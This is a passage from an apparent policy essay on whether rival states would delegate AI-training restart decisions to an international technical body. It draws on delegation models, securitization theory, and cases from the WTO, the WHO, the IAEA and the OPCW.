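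Officials who prepare decisions can still influence them. They gather the facts and write the options, so they may know more than the governments they serve and can steer those governments towards the options they prefer. Dijkstra's article *Shadow bureaucracies and the unilateral control of international secretariats* uses UN peacekeeping to show that states respond by paying for their own experts, who duplicate some of the secretariat's work. Powerful states with unusual preferences have the most to gain from this. LSE's *Book Review* (2017) of a later Dijkstra volume on the UN, the EU and NATO lists shadow bureaucracies as one of three methods of control, along with general rules and not delegating.

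Oksamytna and Lundgren, in *Deference or Disregard*, propose that a secretariat's influence depends on how far its expertise exceeds that of national officials. They developed the idea from how the Security Council treats advice on peacekeeping. In AI, a secretariat might know little more than the governments that matter most, or even less, since the United States and China can both call on leading developers. A panel's advice might therefore carry very little weight with those two, though a great deal with a country that has no frontier laboratory.

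European governments still make the final decisions on defence. *Who calls the shots* (2026), from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, describes how national governments decide EU defence policy unanimously, retain full sovereignty over their military resources and tightly control the European Defence Agency. If close allies with a shared court and parliament have not delegated more than this, rivals would probably need a much stronger reason to do so.

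### The basic trade-off

*Delegation* (2013), a textbook chapter on formal models, describes delegation as a trade-off between the benefit of an agent's expertise and the drawback of its different preferences. A short calculation shows how large each has to be to change the decision.

Let *x* be the right policy for a state, on a scale from −1 (tighten the halt as much as possible) to 1 (loosen it as much as possible). Every value is equally likely, and only the technical body knows *x*. If the state ends up with policy *p*, it loses (*p* − *x*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. A state that must decide without knowing *x* does best to choose 0. Its expected loss is then the average of *x*² between −1 and 1, which is 1/3.

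Now suppose the state delegates to a body with a bias *b*. The body knows *x* but always prefers a policy that is *b* higher, so it chooses *x* + *b* and the state loses exactly *b*². The state also pays a sovereignty cost, *S*, for giving up the decision. It should delegate if

*b*² + *S* < 1/3.

With a bias of 0.3, the state loses only 0.09 from the body's choices, so it does better by delegating as long as *S* is below about 0.243. Once the bias exceeds about 0.58, the state should keep the decision even if it places no value on sovereignty. Formal theorists call the resulting preference for like-minded agents the ally principle.

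In this model, states have more reason to delegate when they know less. If the scale ran from −2 to 2, a state deciding without information would lose 4/3, and it would give up far more sovereignty to avoid that loss. This conflicts with the earlier argument that governments facing unfamiliar risks will plan for a careless panel, though both effects could be real. A government that knows little about AI risk needs a good panel more, but it may also find it harder to tell whether a panel is good.

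### When evidence can replace authority

The calculation leaves out the option of asking the body what it has found and then deciding. If the state can check the evidence, it learns *x*, sets the policy at *x* and loses nothing. It also keeps control, so it avoids the sovereignty loss *S*. This is better for the state than delegation for any bias and any value of *S* above zero. States therefore have a good reason, apart from any general attachment to sovereignty, to create weapons inspectorates that report but do not decide.

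Advice has some value even when nobody can check it. Suppose the body with a bias of 0.3 can make a statement without effort but cannot prove it. It has a reason to exaggerate, and the state knows that. The most it can credibly report is therefore whether *x* is above or below −0.6. The state responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.2 if *x* is above −0.6 and −0.8 if it is below. At *x* = −0.6 the body's favourite policy is −0.3, exactly halfway between those two, so it has no reason to lie about which side *x* is on.

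The state's expected loss falls from 0.333 to about 0.173. Binding delegation would reduce it further, to 0.09, but the state should now agree to it only if *S* is below about 0.083, roughly a third of the previous limit. Much of the apparent case for delegation is therefore a case for asking for advice.

Binding authority is worth its drawbacks in a narrower set of cases, such as when the body has real evidence but can't share it. An examiner might have to show how a model can help build a biological weapon in order to prove that it can. A government might also let a trusted panel examine a secret system but refuse to let its rival see the results. Inspectors with security clearance from each side could solve part of this problem by checking the work on site without taking any data home.

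States may also see the facts but not believe each other's promises to act on them. Here, too, non-binding powers may be enough. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, argue that non-binding rulings have legal consequences because they shape what states expect of one another. They also recall that the United States and the Soviet Union each kept to the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty on strategic weapons, for several years as long as the other did, although the United States had declined to ratify it. A published finding that a model had failed its tests could work similarly, since a government that went ahead anyway would struggle to claim it had misunderstood the rules.

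The remaining case is mutual blocking. Even if two governments accept that a restart is safe, one may refuse because it expects to gain less than the other or wants a concession on something else, and better evidence does not remove either motive.

### A restart decision in numbers

Suppose a government values a safe resumption of training at 10 units and an unsafe one at −100. Before any testing, it puts the chance that resuming is unsafe at 20%. Restarting without advice would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Keeping the halt is worth 0, so the government would prefer to keep it.

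A technical body can do better, even if it wrongly clears 5% of unsafe cases and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. If the parties always follow it, they get a safe restart 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), for an expected gain of 7.2, and an unsafe one 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.05), for an expected loss of 1. Following the body is therefore worth 6.2 to the government.

If the body can only advise, and a rival vetoes 30% of its clearances for reasons unrelated to safety, the advice is worth 0.7 × 6.2 = 4.34. Binding authority would recover the other 1.86 by removing the rival's veto, but it would also remove the government's own. The government should therefore agree to binding authority only if its own veto is worth less than 1.86.

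The size of the potential disaster changes this result in a way that may seem surprising.

| Cost of an unsafe restart | Value of always following the body | Value of advice with a 30% veto | Most the government should pay for binding authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 4.34 | 1.86 |
| 300 | 4.2 | 2.94 | 1.26 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 720 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the stakes rise, authority to force a restart over a rival's objection becomes less valuable, because each clearance the rival blocks is worth less. When the stakes exceed 720, the government would not want to follow this body's clearances without some check of its own.

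The example is greatly simplified. It treats the restart as a single choice, though in practice a body could raise the ceiling in steps and learn from each one. It also treats delay as harmless and assumes that the rival is as likely to veto a safe clearance as an unsafe one. If the rival vetoed every mistaken clearance while still blocking 30% of clearances overall, advice would be worth 5.11 and binding authority only 1.09 more. A government with good experts has a further reason to keep its veto. If its experts could spot half of the mistaken clearances, advice would be worth 4.69 even if the rival's vetoes were random, and binding authority would be worth only 1.51 more.

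The example also assumes that everyone waits when the body refuses, and this matters more than the other simplifications. The body refuses 27% of the time, and the danger is real in about 70% of those cases. If the rival ignores one refusal in ten and restarts, and its restart affects the government just as a joint one would, the expected loss is 0.1 × (0.19 × 100 − 0.08 × 10) = 1.82. A rival that ignores 10% of refusals does almost as much harm as one that vetoes 30% of clearances. If the loss from a disaster is 600 instead of 100, the expected loss from ignored refusals rises to 11.32, while the margin for forcing clearances through falls to 0.36.

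This gives governments a stronger reason to make refusals binding than to make clearances binding. The benefit arises only if the rival would ignore an advisory refusal but obey a binding one, which the model does not cover.

### Rivals who exaggerate

In both examples, the state knows how biased the body is, and nobody lies to the body. Real governments would lobby a panel and could mislead it about what they need. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme 2024) models this problem and finds that states delegate only if they are fairly closely aligned and fairly sure of each other's preferences.

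In their model, each of two states wants a policy that suits its own circumstances but also wants the two policies to be close together. Each state knows only its own ideal policy and can spend resources to signal what that is. The states then either choose their policies separately or let an international organization choose both for their joint benefit. The organization coordinates the policies better. But because its choices respond more strongly to each state's signals, both states have more reason to exaggerate how extreme their ideal policies are, and they waste more resources trying to make their signals credible.

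The formulas in the paper's *Supplementary Information* show how little uncertainty it takes for this waste to cancel the gain. Suppose the two states' ideal policies are expected to be at −1 and 1, and each state cares equally about following its own ideal policy and matching the other's policy. If both ideal points are certain, each state loses about 0.44 when they act separately and 0.40 when they delegate. If each ideal point could instead lie anywhere within 0.5 of its expected position, the losses are about 0.56 and 0.60, so delegation is worse. Delegation stops being the better choice when the uncertainty reaches about 0.26 on either side, which is small compared with the 2 units between the expected positions.

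At intermediate levels of uncertainty, only moderate states choose to delegate. A state that does not care about matching the other state never prefers to delegate, but a partner that cares a lot about matching might pay it to agree if uncertainty is low enough.

The United States and China do badly on both of Awad and Riquelme's conditions. Each would have to guess how much the other fears losing control of AI and wants military advantage, and how soon it would like to resume training. A government that wanted an early restart could overstate the economic harm of waiting, and could keep expensive computing centres on standby to make the claim convincing. A government that was behind might exaggerate its safety concerns to gain time. A binding panel would increase the reward for both tactics. A government confident that it could train safely, whatever its rival did, would be like the state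 that never prefers to delegate.

However, the model deals with preferences, not facts that neither side knows, so it fits disputes over when and how fast to raise a ceiling much better than disputes over whether a particular system is dangerous. A panel that tested systems for danger itself would depend less on what governments told it, though governments could still try to influence which tests it ran.

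One extension in the *Supplementary Information* resembles a halt more closely, because the organization must set a single policy for both states, much as one compute ceiling would apply to everyone. In this extension, the more the states expect to disagree, the less discretion they should give the organization. If the ranges of policy they might want do not overlap, they should give it none and fix the policy themselves in advance. Rivals that far apart would do better to negotiate the ceiling for each stage of a restart before the halt begins, and leave the experts to establish whether the agreed tests have been passed.

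## The view that governments choose which questions count as security

Leaving the tests to experts and the ceiling to governments only works if everyone agrees which part of a decision is technical. The sovereignty argument, under which states would delegate aircraft standards but not their own defence, relies on a similar distinction. A third group of scholars doubts that any subject is inherently technical or inherently a security matter. They think a question becomes a security matter when someone with enough standing calls it one and the relevant audience agrees. If they are right, what governments call a decision to restart AI training could partly determine whether experts make it or only advise on it.

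### The hope of keeping experts out of politics

An older and more optimistic idea is that technical work can be separated from politics. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, made the classic case for it in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He wanted countries to hand specific tasks, such as running railways or controlling disease, to international agencies of specialists. Each agency would have the powers its task required, a principle Mitrany called "technical self-determination". As people came to rely on these agencies, they would have less reason to fight over borders. Ashworth (2005) notes in *David Mitrany and South-East Europe* that this approach, known as functionalism, influenced European integration and the UN's specialised agencies.

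*International functionalism and democracy* examines the common criticism that Mitrany provided for no democratic representation inside the agencies. Even building a railway involves choosing whose land it will cross, and an engineer has no special claim to make that choice.

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, shared Mitrany's interest in limited tasks but doubted they could stay free of politics. In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization, he argued that experts achieve more when governments and interest groups each expect to gain from their work. Cooperation on one task may then create pressure to cooperate on others.

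Functionalists have some evidence. Ginsburg's *International Delegation and State Disaggregation* describes international delegation as especially common in environmental protection, consumer safety and public health, where governments need expert knowledge and conditions change fast. Peter Haas (1992) reported in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on experts and policy that the specialised agencies' share of the UN budget rose from 45.1 percent in 1950 to 60.5 percent in 1985.

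But an agency can spend more money without gaining any authority over its members. Peter Haas also cites early studies of technical cooperation which found that governments were no more willing to give up autonomy in technical fields than in security. Governments became less willing to coordinate as they learned how it would hurt them politically, and many foreign ministries resisted losing influence to technical ministries. These findings count against Mitrany, but they also fit poorly with the sovereignty argument, which implies that governments will be much more protective of security than of anything else.

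### Influence without authority

Peter Haas was more interested in how experts change what governments want. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project they want governments to adopt.

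Specialists first gain influence when governments are uncertain. A government facing an unfamiliar problem, such as a threat to the ozone layer, may not know where its own interests lie, so it turns to specialists to explain the causes and what is at stake. Some of them later take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their ideas can remain influential after the crisis ends.

Haas did not expect this influence to override power, and how far governments follow such networks still depends heavily on the distribution of power among states. A study in the same journal issue, on the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments have tended to decide on political grounds.

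Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared idea and practice of nuclear arms control, even though nuclear weapons might, on this view, look like the least promising subject for experts. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations of one depended on the experts' theories and models. The community was made up of several factions that had common ground against various rivals. Political leaders took up some of its ideas, which then spread to other countries.

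So experts can matter a great deal even on a subject central to national security. In this case they influenced how leaders understood the problem, but governments kept the decisions, as they did when they convened scientists in 1958 to study how to police a ban on nuclear tests. It is hard to say how often experts have this much influence. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that the concept of epistemic communities has developed little since 1992 and that most studies look at a single case, usually a group of scientists.

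### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitization theory starts with what politicians say. In the 1980s many scholars wanted to extend the idea of security from armies to the environment, welfare and migration. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, asked what makes something a security problem. He answered that "security" is a speech act, meaning that saying it performs an action, like making a promise, rather than describing something. A minister who calls migration a threat to the nation's survival is claiming a right to use exceptional means to stop it.

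Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a fuller theory in *Security* (1998). In their account, an actor such as a political leader, a government department or a pressure group declares that something threatens the existence of a state, a population or something else that people value. This "securitizing move" succeeds if the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for exceptional measures. Whether the audience does so depends on the circumstances and the speaker's standing. If the move succeeds, officials can set aside rules that would otherwise bind them. The issue can later return to ordinary political bargaining.

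Wæver worries mainly that people in power can use the security label to take control of an issue, because the state and its elites ultimately define what the special right covers. Wæver compares challenging them to playing a game against an opponent who can change the rules at any time. An international technical body could face the same problem. If a member state can reclassify the body's subject as a security matter, it can take a decision back without amending the treaty that gave the body its job.

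The audience is harder to identify. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, describes how later scholars gave the audience a more active role. Others asked whether the theory applies outside liberal democracies, and a study of China concluded that it does if scholars adapt their ideas of the audience and of extraordinary politics. A government in a treaty dispute has at least two audiences. It may convince its own legislature that an issue is a matter of survival but fail to convince the other parties to the treaty.

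### The security exception in trade law

Trade law is a good test of the theory because calling a measure "security" can have a direct legal effect. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) depart from their ordinary obligations on the grounds it lists. Its most disputed paragraph permits any action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to the arms trade or military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

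Some governments read the words "which it considers" as making the exception self-judging, so that each state decides whether it applies. On that reading, a tariff falls outside the WTO's authority once a government calls it a security measure, and the exception could cover almost anything. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked in 1971 that "trade policy is national security policy" (quoted in Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021, *Separating the Political from the Economic*).

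No WTO panel ruled on the claim until 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was obstructing goods in transit through Russian territory. For example, a 2016 rule let Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan or the Kyrgyz Republic enter Russia only from Belarus. Russia argued that it had sole discretion over its security and that the panel could only note that it had invoked the exception. It did not defend the restrictions on their merits. The United States, which joined the case as a third party, went further in a submission quoted in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), telling the panel that national security issues are political matters that WTO dispute settlement cannot review or resolve.

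The WTO panel rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the three situations are meant to limit a member's discretion, which they could not do if the member also decided whether they had arisen. A panel can therefore decide for itself whether there is a war or an emergency. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes alone do not qualify. The drafting history supported this reading. The American negotiators who proposed the emergency clause in the 1940s were thinking mainly of 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but had already taken measures to protect itself.

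The panel used this power lightly. It found that an emergency had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014, partly because the UN General Assembly had recognized the conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. It then let Russia define its own essential security interests, provided it did so in good faith, and asked only whether the restrictions could plausibly protect them. The panel thought they could, so Russia won. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, suggests that this deference somewhat weakens the argument of governments that accuse the WTO of usurping their role. The note also warns that a broad reading of the clause on military supplies could create a major loophole, since armed forces need so many goods. Neither side appealed, but the United States called the report "seriously flawed".

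The steel cases put more strain on the system. In 2018 the United States imposed extra duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, saying that imports threatened its national security. It exempted Argentina, Australia, Brazil and South Korea, but not Norway or Turkey, both NATO allies. Norway, Turkey, Switzerland and China all complained, and in December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States in all four cases.

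The United States based its defence partly on international statements of concern about global excess steel capacity. In the Chinese case, the WTO (2022) panel did not find that the duties were a response to war or any other emergency in international relations, so the exception could not justify them. Kobayashi, a Japanese scholar, explains in a commentary on the ruling that the panel required an emergency to be at least comparable to war in gravity.

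The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2022) responded the same day. It described excess capacity in China and elsewhere as an "existential threat" to steel and aluminium makers in market economies and a threat to national security. This is almost exactly the language securitization theorists would predict. The office also said that the United States would not "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and did not intend to remove the duties.

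The US government then gave notice of an appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States was blocking new judges, according to *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The appeal therefore put the rulings on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, a law firm's briefing. The United States also wanted the WTO's members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI. That would have moved the question from independent panels to governments acting together, or from delegation to pooling.

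Neither the complaining states nor the panels accepted the American claim, but the United States kept control of its tariffs anyway. Smaller countries may find this harder. Sweden limited shoe imports in 1975, arguing that its defence planning required a domestic shoe industry. Other GATT members openly doubted this, and in 1977 Sweden lifted the quotas on leather and plastic shoes.

### Who declares a health emergency

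In health, governments have let an international official decide what counts as an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General takes advice from a committee of outside experts but does not have to follow it. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee opposed it.

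Declaring an emergency gives the Director-General little control over what happens next. It leads to temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as non-binding advice, on matters such as travel and trade. When the WHO declared an emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, it recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. Even in an emergency, the Director-General only reports a finding (rung 2) and makes recommendations (rung 3) on the ladder of powers set out earlier.

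National leaders made their own declarations and introduced exceptional powers. In March 2020 President Macron declared France "at war" with the virus, and other leaders used similar language as they introduced curfews and lockdowns. Baele and Thomson treat this as a textbook case of securitization, but note that Sweden avoided such language and appealed to individual responsibility. Both countries faced the same virus, so the biological threat alone cannot explain why their leaders described it differently.

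The label can also change which officials are in charge within a country. When President Obama made Ebola a national security priority in 2014, he set up a military command centre in Liberia to support the civilian effort. Stefan Elbe acknowledged that treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue can raise awareness and money, but he warned that it favours national responses over international cooperation and shifts work from civil society to military and intelligence organizations.

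In June 2024 the WHO's member states adopted amendments to the regulations. The amendments allowed the Director-General to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert, but left the WHO's recommendations non-binding. Amendments take effect for every party that does not object in time, much like the shipping rules described earlier. The United States formally rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, objected that they could interfere with the country's sovereign right to make health policy.

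This rejection is weaker evidence for the labelling view than it seems, because the US government appealed directly to sovereignty and did not need to call disease a security threat. The body it was resisting could also only advise. Governments may have let the Director-General keep the power to declare an emergency mainly because a declaration obliges them to do so little.

### Whether labels follow power

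A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the labels made any difference. Perhaps governments call an issue "security" because they already think a great deal depends on it, and get their way because they are powerful. The label would then only indicate who was going to control the issue anyway.

The history of Article XXI gives this objection some support. The 2019 WTO panel observed that governments had mostly used the emergency clause in armed conflicts and acute international crises, and had generally kept ordinary trade disputes separate. If a government could turn anything into a security matter by saying so, it is surprising that so few used the clause to protect their industries. They may have held back, though, because they expected other members to reject the claim or copy it, in which case the audience would matter after all.

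Wæver does not think governments are completely free to choose which problems they label as security. In his account, security problems threaten a state's sovereignty or independence in a particularly rapid or dramatic way. The original theory does not explain why leaders use the label, so a sceptic can reply that they use it because the stakes are high.

The United States has protected its steel industry on two different grounds, which allows a rough comparison. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent under rules that let countries shelter an industry from a surge in imports. The Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, the European Union threatened to retaliate, and Bush lifted them within a month. In 2018 the government justified new steel tariffs on security grounds, and when it lost the resulting case in 2022, it refused to remove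 them.

Steel had probably not become much more important to American defence in the meantime, so the security label is plausibly part of the explanation. But China was producing far more steel by 2018, the United States had grown more hostile to the WTO, and by the time the panels ruled there was no Appellate Body to make a ruling final. Washington might have ignored the panels even without the legal argument that the label gave it.

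Better evidence would come from cases in which the label changed but the stakes did not. If labels shape control, a technical body should lose authority soon after a government reclassifies its subject as a security matter, even if the danger is unchanged, and regain some when the issue returns to ordinary politics. If labels only follow stakes and power, authority should move when the danger or the military value of a technology changes, whatever governments call it. Internal records would support the sceptic if they showed that officials had already decided to keep control and then looked for a security justification.

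Cases where the audience's judgment and the balance of power favor different outcomes would be especially useful for testing securitization theory. When a strong government keeps control after its audience has rejected the security claim, as the United States did over steel, power explains the outcome better than persuasion does. The theory would have stronger support if a weak government won back control of an issue because stronger states had accepted its claim.

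Weapons treaties are another way to test this view. Governments everywhere treat nuclear and chemical weapons as security matters, so if some weapons inspectorates can decide much more than others, the security label cannot explain the difference.

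## What weapons treaties let their technical bodies decide

Governments use existing international organizations to monitor disarmament more than they do for most other kinds of treaty, and they let inspectors into sites that a trade official would never see. But they hold back the power to judge whether a state has broken the treaty and to decide what should happen if it has.

### A random sample of treaties

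For *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (2008), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN Treaty Series, where UN members have to register their treaties. Almost half of the agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes, which frequently goes to an existing court or arbitration tribunal. States delegate more to outside bodies when a treaty has many parties with little in common, and when it has to deal with uncertainty or temptations to cheat.

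*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) reports that delegation in the sample was unrelated to whether a superpower had signed. This is surprising if the strongest states are the most reluctant to accept outside authority. But the result combines all four fields, so it may not hold for security alone.

The most useful figures on security are about monitoring. In *Information & International Agreements*, an unfinished draft, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) counted who checks compliance in 235 treaties.

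| Field | Treaties | Any monitoring | By member states | By a body the treaty creates | By an existing international organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 58% | 29% | 4% | 6% |
| Environment | 43 | 49% | 42% | 23% | 19% |
| Human rights | 42 | 57% | 50% | 31% | 36% |
| Security | 47 | 62% | 55% | 9% | 21% |
| *Disarmament only* | 9 | 89% | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| *Other security* | 38 | 55% | 53% | 3% | 13% |

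Security treaties are slightly more likely than other treaties to include some monitoring, and over three times as likely as economic treaties to assign it to an existing organization. The difference is larger for on-site inspections. Among treaties that provide for collecting data on compliance, 83 percent of those on security use such inspections, compared with 41 percent on the environment, 16 percent on human rights and none on economics. Under the sovereignty argument, having foreign officials on national territory is among the heaviest losses a state can suffer, so states should resist inspections most in security treaties, but that is where they accept them most often.

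Disarmament treaties account for much of the role that intergovernmental organizations play in monitoring, but the disarmament figures come from very few treaties. Koremenos's 2016 book, *The Continent of International Law*, reports that 63 percent of them involve these organizations in monitoring, compared with 56 percent in the other work of the same title. The book probably leaves out treaties with no monitoring, since five treaties are 56 percent of nine and 63 percent of eight. If one more or one fewer treaty involved these organizations, either figure would change by over ten points.

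Koremenos and Raustiala also tried to separate a treaty's subject from the problem it has to solve. The predicted chance that states would let someone else do the monitoring was 71 percent when they could not easily see what the others were doing and also faced another obstacle, such as an incentive to cheat. It was 33 percent when they faced only the other obstacle. For treaties with both problems, the estimates imply a chance of roughly 80 percent in economics, 60 percent in security and 55 percent in the environment.

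Treaties on security do seem to have less outside monitoring because of their subject, but the effect is no larger than it is for treaties on the environment. Part of the gap between security and economic treaties is also misleading, because the outside monitors in economic treaties are mostly private investors who can bring a claim against a foreign government. The draft describes all these estimates as very preliminary.

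Koremenos's book reports that almost half of the treaties on economics and human rights contain formal punishments, and that the share is much lower for security and the environment. The 2009 paper, which used a smaller version of the sample, found that only 28 percent of security treaties (seven of 25) gave any procedural right or duty to a body other than a state, compared with 38 percent in economics, 44 percent in the environment and 74 percent in human rights.

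Vague drafting does not explain the lack of enforcement. Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, rated 36 percent of security treaties as very precise, the same share as for economic treaties and more than twice the share for human rights treaties. In their arms control example, if two superpowers agreed only to "reduce" their missiles, the one that cut far more would be worse off than with no treaty, so the rivals need exact numbers. Across the whole sample, more precise treaties are less likely to delegate disputes to an international body, so exact limits may partly replace a judge.

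Security organizations also look fairly ordinary in data on whole organizations. In Hooghe and Marks's dataset, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe both score 0.28 on delegation and zero on pooling, the same as the Southern African Customs Union. Hooghe and Marks find that the number of members and the range of subjects matter more. States delegate more to organizations that cover many subjects but are less willing to pool authority in them, while organizations with many members tend to have more delegation and more pooling. A weapons inspectorate usually has many members and one narrow task. On this evidence, its members might well decide by majority vote even if the subject were not weapons.

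### What treaty texts leave out

Koremenos's coders worked from the text of each agreement, which made their work consistent. At least two people coded each treaty independently, and they disagreed on only about 4 percent of the questions. But the text doesn't fully show who has power. For example, governments watch one another with satellites and seismometers that don't appear in most treaties. The sample also leaves out informal agreements and gives a minor bilateral deal the same weight as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

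Treaties in the same broad category can also differ in important ways. Koremenos and Raustiala distinguish "police patrols", in which someone checks regularly, from "fire alarms", in which checking starts with a complaint. Their example of a fire alarm is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which gives every party the right to request an on-site inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties a similar right, but makes an inspection far easier to start. A test-ban inspection needs votes from 30 of the 51 governments on the treaty's council, while a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 governments vote against it.

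A state can also use national law to take back part of what a treaty grants. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The following year, Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a power that does not appear in the convention's text.

### Nuclear inspectors report and governors vote

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires all its members to accept these checks except the five it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. Those five voluntarily admit the agency to some civilian sites, but no international inspectorate checks their arsenals. The five include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI halt.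 Both expect other states to accept international inspection but have never accepted it for their own nuclear weapons.

Elsewhere the agency's staff have considerable freedom. They decide when to make routine inspections, within limits agreed with each state, and draw their own conclusions from the results. They are allowed to withhold commercial secrets from other governments. They can also use satellite images and intelligence that governments provide. This practice grew after 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme alongside the one the inspectors were visiting.

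The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for a special inspection at a place the state has not declared, but it cannot enter without the state's consent. In February 1993 it asked to inspect two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Under the IAEA's founding statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the agency's director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a political organ of 35 member states. The board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The statute has inspectors report "non-compliance", but in practice the staff describe failures and breaches, and the board decides, by a simple majority of those voting, whether to call them non-compliance.

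Iran's case shows how much room this leaves to governments. In November 2003 the director general reported that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for 18 years, including work on enriching uranium, and had breached its obligations. The board deplored this but made no finding of non-compliance, while Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate limits on the programme. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. On 24 September the board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance, citing the November 2003 report as evidence.

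The facts in that report were 22 months old, but the diplomacy had changed. The board took another four months to refer the case to the Security Council, voting 27 to 3 with 5 abstentions on 4 February 2006. Russia and China had abstained in September but voted for the referral. The Council imposed sanctions that December.

The board treated South Korea much more leniently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The director general called this a matter of serious concern. The board agreed, but did not find non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. The two cases differed in scale, and South Korea cooperated much more fully, so a panel of experts might also have treated them differently, but no rule required the board to do so.

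The board next found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, years after the 2015 nuclear deal had begun to break down. The director general had reported that Iran had still not explained traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. The resolution passed with 19 votes in favour, three against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstentions. It did not refer the case to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Neither country needed the board's permission to attack, and the board had no power to stop them.

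On compliance, the agency's staff are on rung 2 of the ladder set out earlier: they report findings, and governments decide what the findings mean. The board would have found it very hard to condemn Iran if the inspectors had found nothing, so a finding from experts seems to have been necessary for a vote against Iran, but not sufficient. That would give the staff more influence over clearing a state than over condemning one.

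### An inspection that is hard to block

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to taking a decision away from governments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers it through a Technical Secretariat and an Executive Council of 41 governments. The secretariat inspects declared sites and must tell the council about any doubts it has over a state's compliance, but it has no authority to rule on them.

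Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Because the threshold counts all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection go ahead.

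This resembles rung 4, where a decision stands unless governments block it, but here a government makes the decision instead of the secretariat. The experts must go where the accusing government sends them, gather facts and write a report. The council then considers whether the accused state has broken the convention. The conference of all the parties can restrict that state's rights or take a grave case to the United Nations.

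The drafters also protected secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Under an arrangement called managed access, the inspected state can cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors see. It must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may deter cheating, or governments may think requesting one would be unwise. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could face a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return. The record does not show which explanation is right. Either way, the treaty's strongest inspection power remains untested, and it is unclear whether a major power would obey it.

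During the war in Syria, the secretariat gained a different power, which was to say who had used chemical weapons. From 2014 an OPCW mission investigated whether such weapons had been used there, but its mandate did not let it say who was responsible. The Security Council gave that job to a joint UN and OPCW team in 2015. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In late 2017 Russia vetoed proposals to renew the team's mandate, and the team shut down.

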